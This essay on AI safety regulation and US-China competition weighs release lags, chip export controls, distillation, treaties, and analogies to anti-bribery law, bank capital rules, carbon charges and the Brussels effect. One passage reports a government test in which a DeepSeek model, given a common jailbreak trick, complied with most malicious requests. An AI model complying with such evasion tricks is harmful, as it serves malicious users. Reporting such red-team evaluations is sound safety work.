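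The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese models may have lagged by less than seven months for part of the year.

These estimates compare release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months to the lead, based on its author's personal estimate.

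Other measures make the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. But a difference in scores doesn't translate directly into time. On a test where the best score rises by 5% a year, a gap of 2.7% represents more than six months of progress.

Chinese developers appear to do less safety work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation as of 2025. It also cites a test by CAISI, a US government centre. When testers used a common trick for evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but it did not run the CAISI test.

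China has its own AI rules. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, an early reply to the claim that America can't regulate AI and stay competitive, pointed to China's compulsory security assessments for recommendation algorithms and its proposal to make companies liable for what their chatbots produce. Such rules can also slow Chinese releases, though they deal mainly with content the state dislikes.

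### Does a lead of some months leave room for tests?

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. According to 80,000 Hours, Sacks has put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The New Indian Express quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China had the lead.

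Chinese models trail by seven months on average. A three-month test before release would use up only three of those months, and it would delay sales rather than research. However, even a week of testing is too long if every month counts equally.

Longer waits before release might reduce the American lead less than they appear to, because Chinese developers learn from American models, partly by training on their answers. ChinaTalk relays an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, of which the Chinese recover about six and a half by copying. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it. The gap between the two countries' best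 models, released or not, might then hardly change, although the gap between their released models would shrink for a time.

This argument depends on keeping the model's weights secret during the tests, since a thief who copied them would have the model before American customers did. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) notes that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state, and lists time to improve security among the benefits of going slower.

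A rule on internal use would shrink the lead more than a rule on sales. Under the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, a developer whose new models each speed up research by half would lose 30 to 45 days' work per generation. A seven-month lead over a Chinese rival that neither waits nor depends on American models would last about seven generations with a 60-day wait and just under five with a 90-day wait.

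Parrack thinks the United States could accept even this, because its lead in computing power matters more than its lead in research. He estimates the national advantage in computing power over China at nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about three and a half times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead and later match China's speed with only part of its computing power. He adds that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time overall. These figures are estimates, and Parrack assumes from the start that slowing down is good for safety. The 1.9 in particular depends on how well research can be divided among many machines.

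Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that if rivals catch up within months anyway, a country that abandons safety rules gains only a brief advantage and loses the protection for good. But a short lead also limits how strictly one country can regulate its own developers before they fall behind. Amodei accepts that limit and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

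Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. American officials and commentators also worry about China's engineers, electricity and data, though Qian thinks none of these can make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If any Chinese strength counts as a reason to wait, the demand to "get ahead first" can postpone a safety law indefinitely.

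### Protecting the lead with export controls

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of these export controls think they make safety rules practical. A developer whose rival is a year behind has more time to test than one whose rival is a month behind. Anthropic argues that a very close race would make companies skip precautions and governments reluctant to regulate. It believes tighter controls and measures against copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control.

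Chinese companies can get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. Because of this, a Commerce Department rule has required licences since 19 November 2026 for certain shipments to foreign data centres that serve those companies. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that members of both parties want to add further limits to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences. thezvi lists it among three bills that Amodei supports.

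Restricting chips also addresses only part of the problem if Chinese companies recover six and a half months by copying models. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious users has cut the data copiers obtain by 90% to 99%, but it expects them to find ways around these measures. A model that writes software has to show customers the code, which competitors can train on.

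Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the US export controls on AI chips a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese chipmakers and caused Nvidia to lose much of its Chinese market. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection with an analysis in which Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The analysis supports the controls for the next few years, which matter most if AI is advancing quickly, but it doesn't show that China will still be behind in ten years. Neither company is neutral, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

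Another objection is that controls don't change China's reasons for racing. A column in The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to pause. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe, but reducing its supply of chips doesn't have this effect. The column adds that the measures meant to slow China would also slow India and every other country that buys American chips.

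### Talking to Beijing

A treaty would extend the rules to competitors abroad. Amodei's September essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Compliance is harder to check at the higher levels. Amodei compares a limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

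The United States and China have started with easier steps. After President Xi's visit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay, but wants the United States to keep its export controls during the talks.

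This dialogue doesn't require either country to test or withhold an AI model, so it doesn't yet bring any competitor under a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop safely when each quickly learns that the other has stopped, but an incident report doesn't give them that information. The dialogue might still help, as in the Leuven model, if accounts of American accidents persuade Chinese officials that haste is more dangerous than they thought.

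### Bribes

The United States has restricted its own companies before other countries restricted theirs. In the 1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments, many to foreign officials. In 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime to bribe a foreign official for business. Companies from other rich countries remained free to pay such bribes, and some, including German ones, could deduct them from their taxable income.

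The economist James Hines estimated in 1995 that American business activity in the more corrupt countries fell sharply after the United States banned its firms from bribing foreign officials in 1977. He concluded that the ban had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important in foreign business. An earlier study by John Graham had found no damage to American exports, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Similarly, a testing law that binds only one AI developer lets a competitor outside the law serve that developer's customers.

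After the United States banned foreign bribery, American companies had a reason to want the ban extended to their rivals. In 1988, Congress asked the president to negotiate an agreement with the other members of the OECD. The members signed a convention against foreign bribery in December 1997, 20 years after the American law.

Alvaro Cuervo-Cazurra studied foreign investment in 103 countries and found that investors from countries bound by the OECD convention against foreign bribery reduced their investment in corrupt countries. American investors did so only once the convention was in place, although the US had banned foreign bribery much earlier. He concluded that laws against bribery abroad need to exist in several countries to work.

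Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky later surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam with a method that hides each company's answer. They found that companies from countries in the OECD's anti-bribery convention paid fewer bribes after the OECD began a stricter round of reviews of how governments enforced it. In another study, they and two co-authors found signs that companies from countries outside the convention were bribing more. China is the most important trading country outside it.

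Countries that adopt a common rule may still not enforce it. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, judged in 2022 that only two of the 47 trading countries it reviewed, the United States and Switzerland, were actively enforcing their laws against foreign bribery. In February 2025 President Trump paused new American cases for 180 days, arguing that the law put American companies at a disadvantage.

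### Bank capital

Bank regulators extended a common standard to competitors faster. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors do. Holding more makes a bank safer, but lending borrowed money is more profitable. After Latin American governments stopped paying their debts in the early 1980s, Congress pressed for banks to hold more capital. American banks objected that Japanese banks, which held much less, would take their business.

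In January 1987, American and British regulators agreed on a joint standard for bank capital. Foreign banks that wanted to expand in New York and London had reason to fear they would have to meet it. Within 18 months, regulators from the main financial centres had agreed to the Basel accord. It required international banks, by the end of 1992, to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their loans and other assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord.

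Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Basel accord was mainly a way to move the cost of American regulation onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones. On this view, it served American and British banks at least as much as it served stability. Ethan Kapstein had described it more favorably, as a solution to a problem all the regulators shared.

Investors do not seem to have expected the accord to hurt Japanese banks. John Wagster found that the banks' shareholders gained about 32% over the events leading to the accord, which he took as evidence that it had failed to level the field. Japan had won the right for its banks to count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. When Tokyo's stock market crashed in 1990, that capital shrank and Japanese banks cut their lending abroad.

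The accord's sponsors wanted it partly for selfish reasons, but banks were better protected after it was adopted. The average capital ratio of large banks in the countries that wrote the accord rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, though the recession of the early 1990s may explain part of the increase.

In 1987, both countries controlled access to financial centres that their competitors needed. The United States has less to withhold from Chinese AI developers, which earn most of their money at home.

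### Factories and carbon

Environmental rules offer the most evidence on whether production moves to places with laxer laws, and they show that some production does. Rema Hanna found that American multinationals subject to tighter air-pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and foreign output by about 9%. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American imports from Canada and Mexico between 1977 and 1986 and attributed about a tenth of the average industry's growth in trade to pollution costs. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri cites, concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technology.

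A small effect on trade can still do serious harm in one place. A US rule that took effect in 2009 cut the limit for lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, and battery recycling moved to Mexico. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that more babies near Mexican recycling plants were born underweight afterward.

Most factories stay because moving is expensive and pollution control is a small part of their costs. An AI company might move its staff more easily than a cement company could move its kilns, but it also needs huge data centres, which take years to build. The more immediate danger in AI is that customers will switch to a foreign model, which they can do in minutes.

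The European Union has dealt with the problem by charging importers. European steelmakers have to pay for their carbon emissions, so since January 2026 importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a matching charge. If making a tonne of foreign steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the producer has already paid €10 per tonne at home, the importer would owe 2 × (80 − 10) = €140. The charge grows in stages until 2034, as European producers lose the free emission permits that have protected them.

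The EU's carbon charge on imported steel levels competition inside Europe. A European steelmaker that exports to India still pays more for its emissions than its Indian rivals do, and steel that never enters the EU escapes the charge. It is too early to measure the charge's effects. The equivalent for AI would be to require foreign models to pass the same tests as domestic ones before sale. Foreign developers could still skip the tests for models they use or sell elsewhere.

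### Can a large market export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread around the world. Companies often follow them everywhere, even though no foreign government asks them to. Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, with capable regulators and strict rules. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper for companies to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for each market.

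When the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, so that the law wouldn't cover them.

In 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the idea to AI. They thought parts of the planned AI Act were likely to spread, both through companies' products and through foreign laws. Bradford's last condition explains why only parts would. A frontier model is expensive to train, so a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. If European law affects how the developer trains the model or protects its weights, everyone benefits. But the developer can easily vary the release date and the filters on the model's answers by country.

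Companies have varied release dates often.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple's AI features for the iPhone | October 2024 | End of March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |

Google and Meta delayed launching AI products in the EU after the Irish data protection authority raised privacy questions, and Apple blamed a European competition law for its own delay. Meta has also withheld some models from the EU altogether. The licence for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, did not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that can interpret images.

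None of these delays came from the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, which took effect only in August 2025. The delays are therefore weak evidence about whether safety tests keep products out of Europe. But they show that a developer can follow a strict market's rules and still release early elsewhere, so a required testing period in Europe would remove a faster competitor's head start only among European customers.

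Most of the companies eventually came to Europe. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive warned that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act, a threat Abiri cites. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, Italy's data protection authority had blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Shortly before the block ended, OpenAI gave users everywhere the option to turn off their chat history, which may have been an example of the Brussels effect.

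The threat of losing a market has less effect on a developer that earns little there. Most Chinese companies give their best models away, and the six leading ones together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If a Western country banned an untested open-weight model, the developer would lose few sales. The law could still stop large businesses and cloud services from offering the model, which would protect regulated developers from some of the competition. But it could not easily stop private users who had already downloaded the weights from using it.
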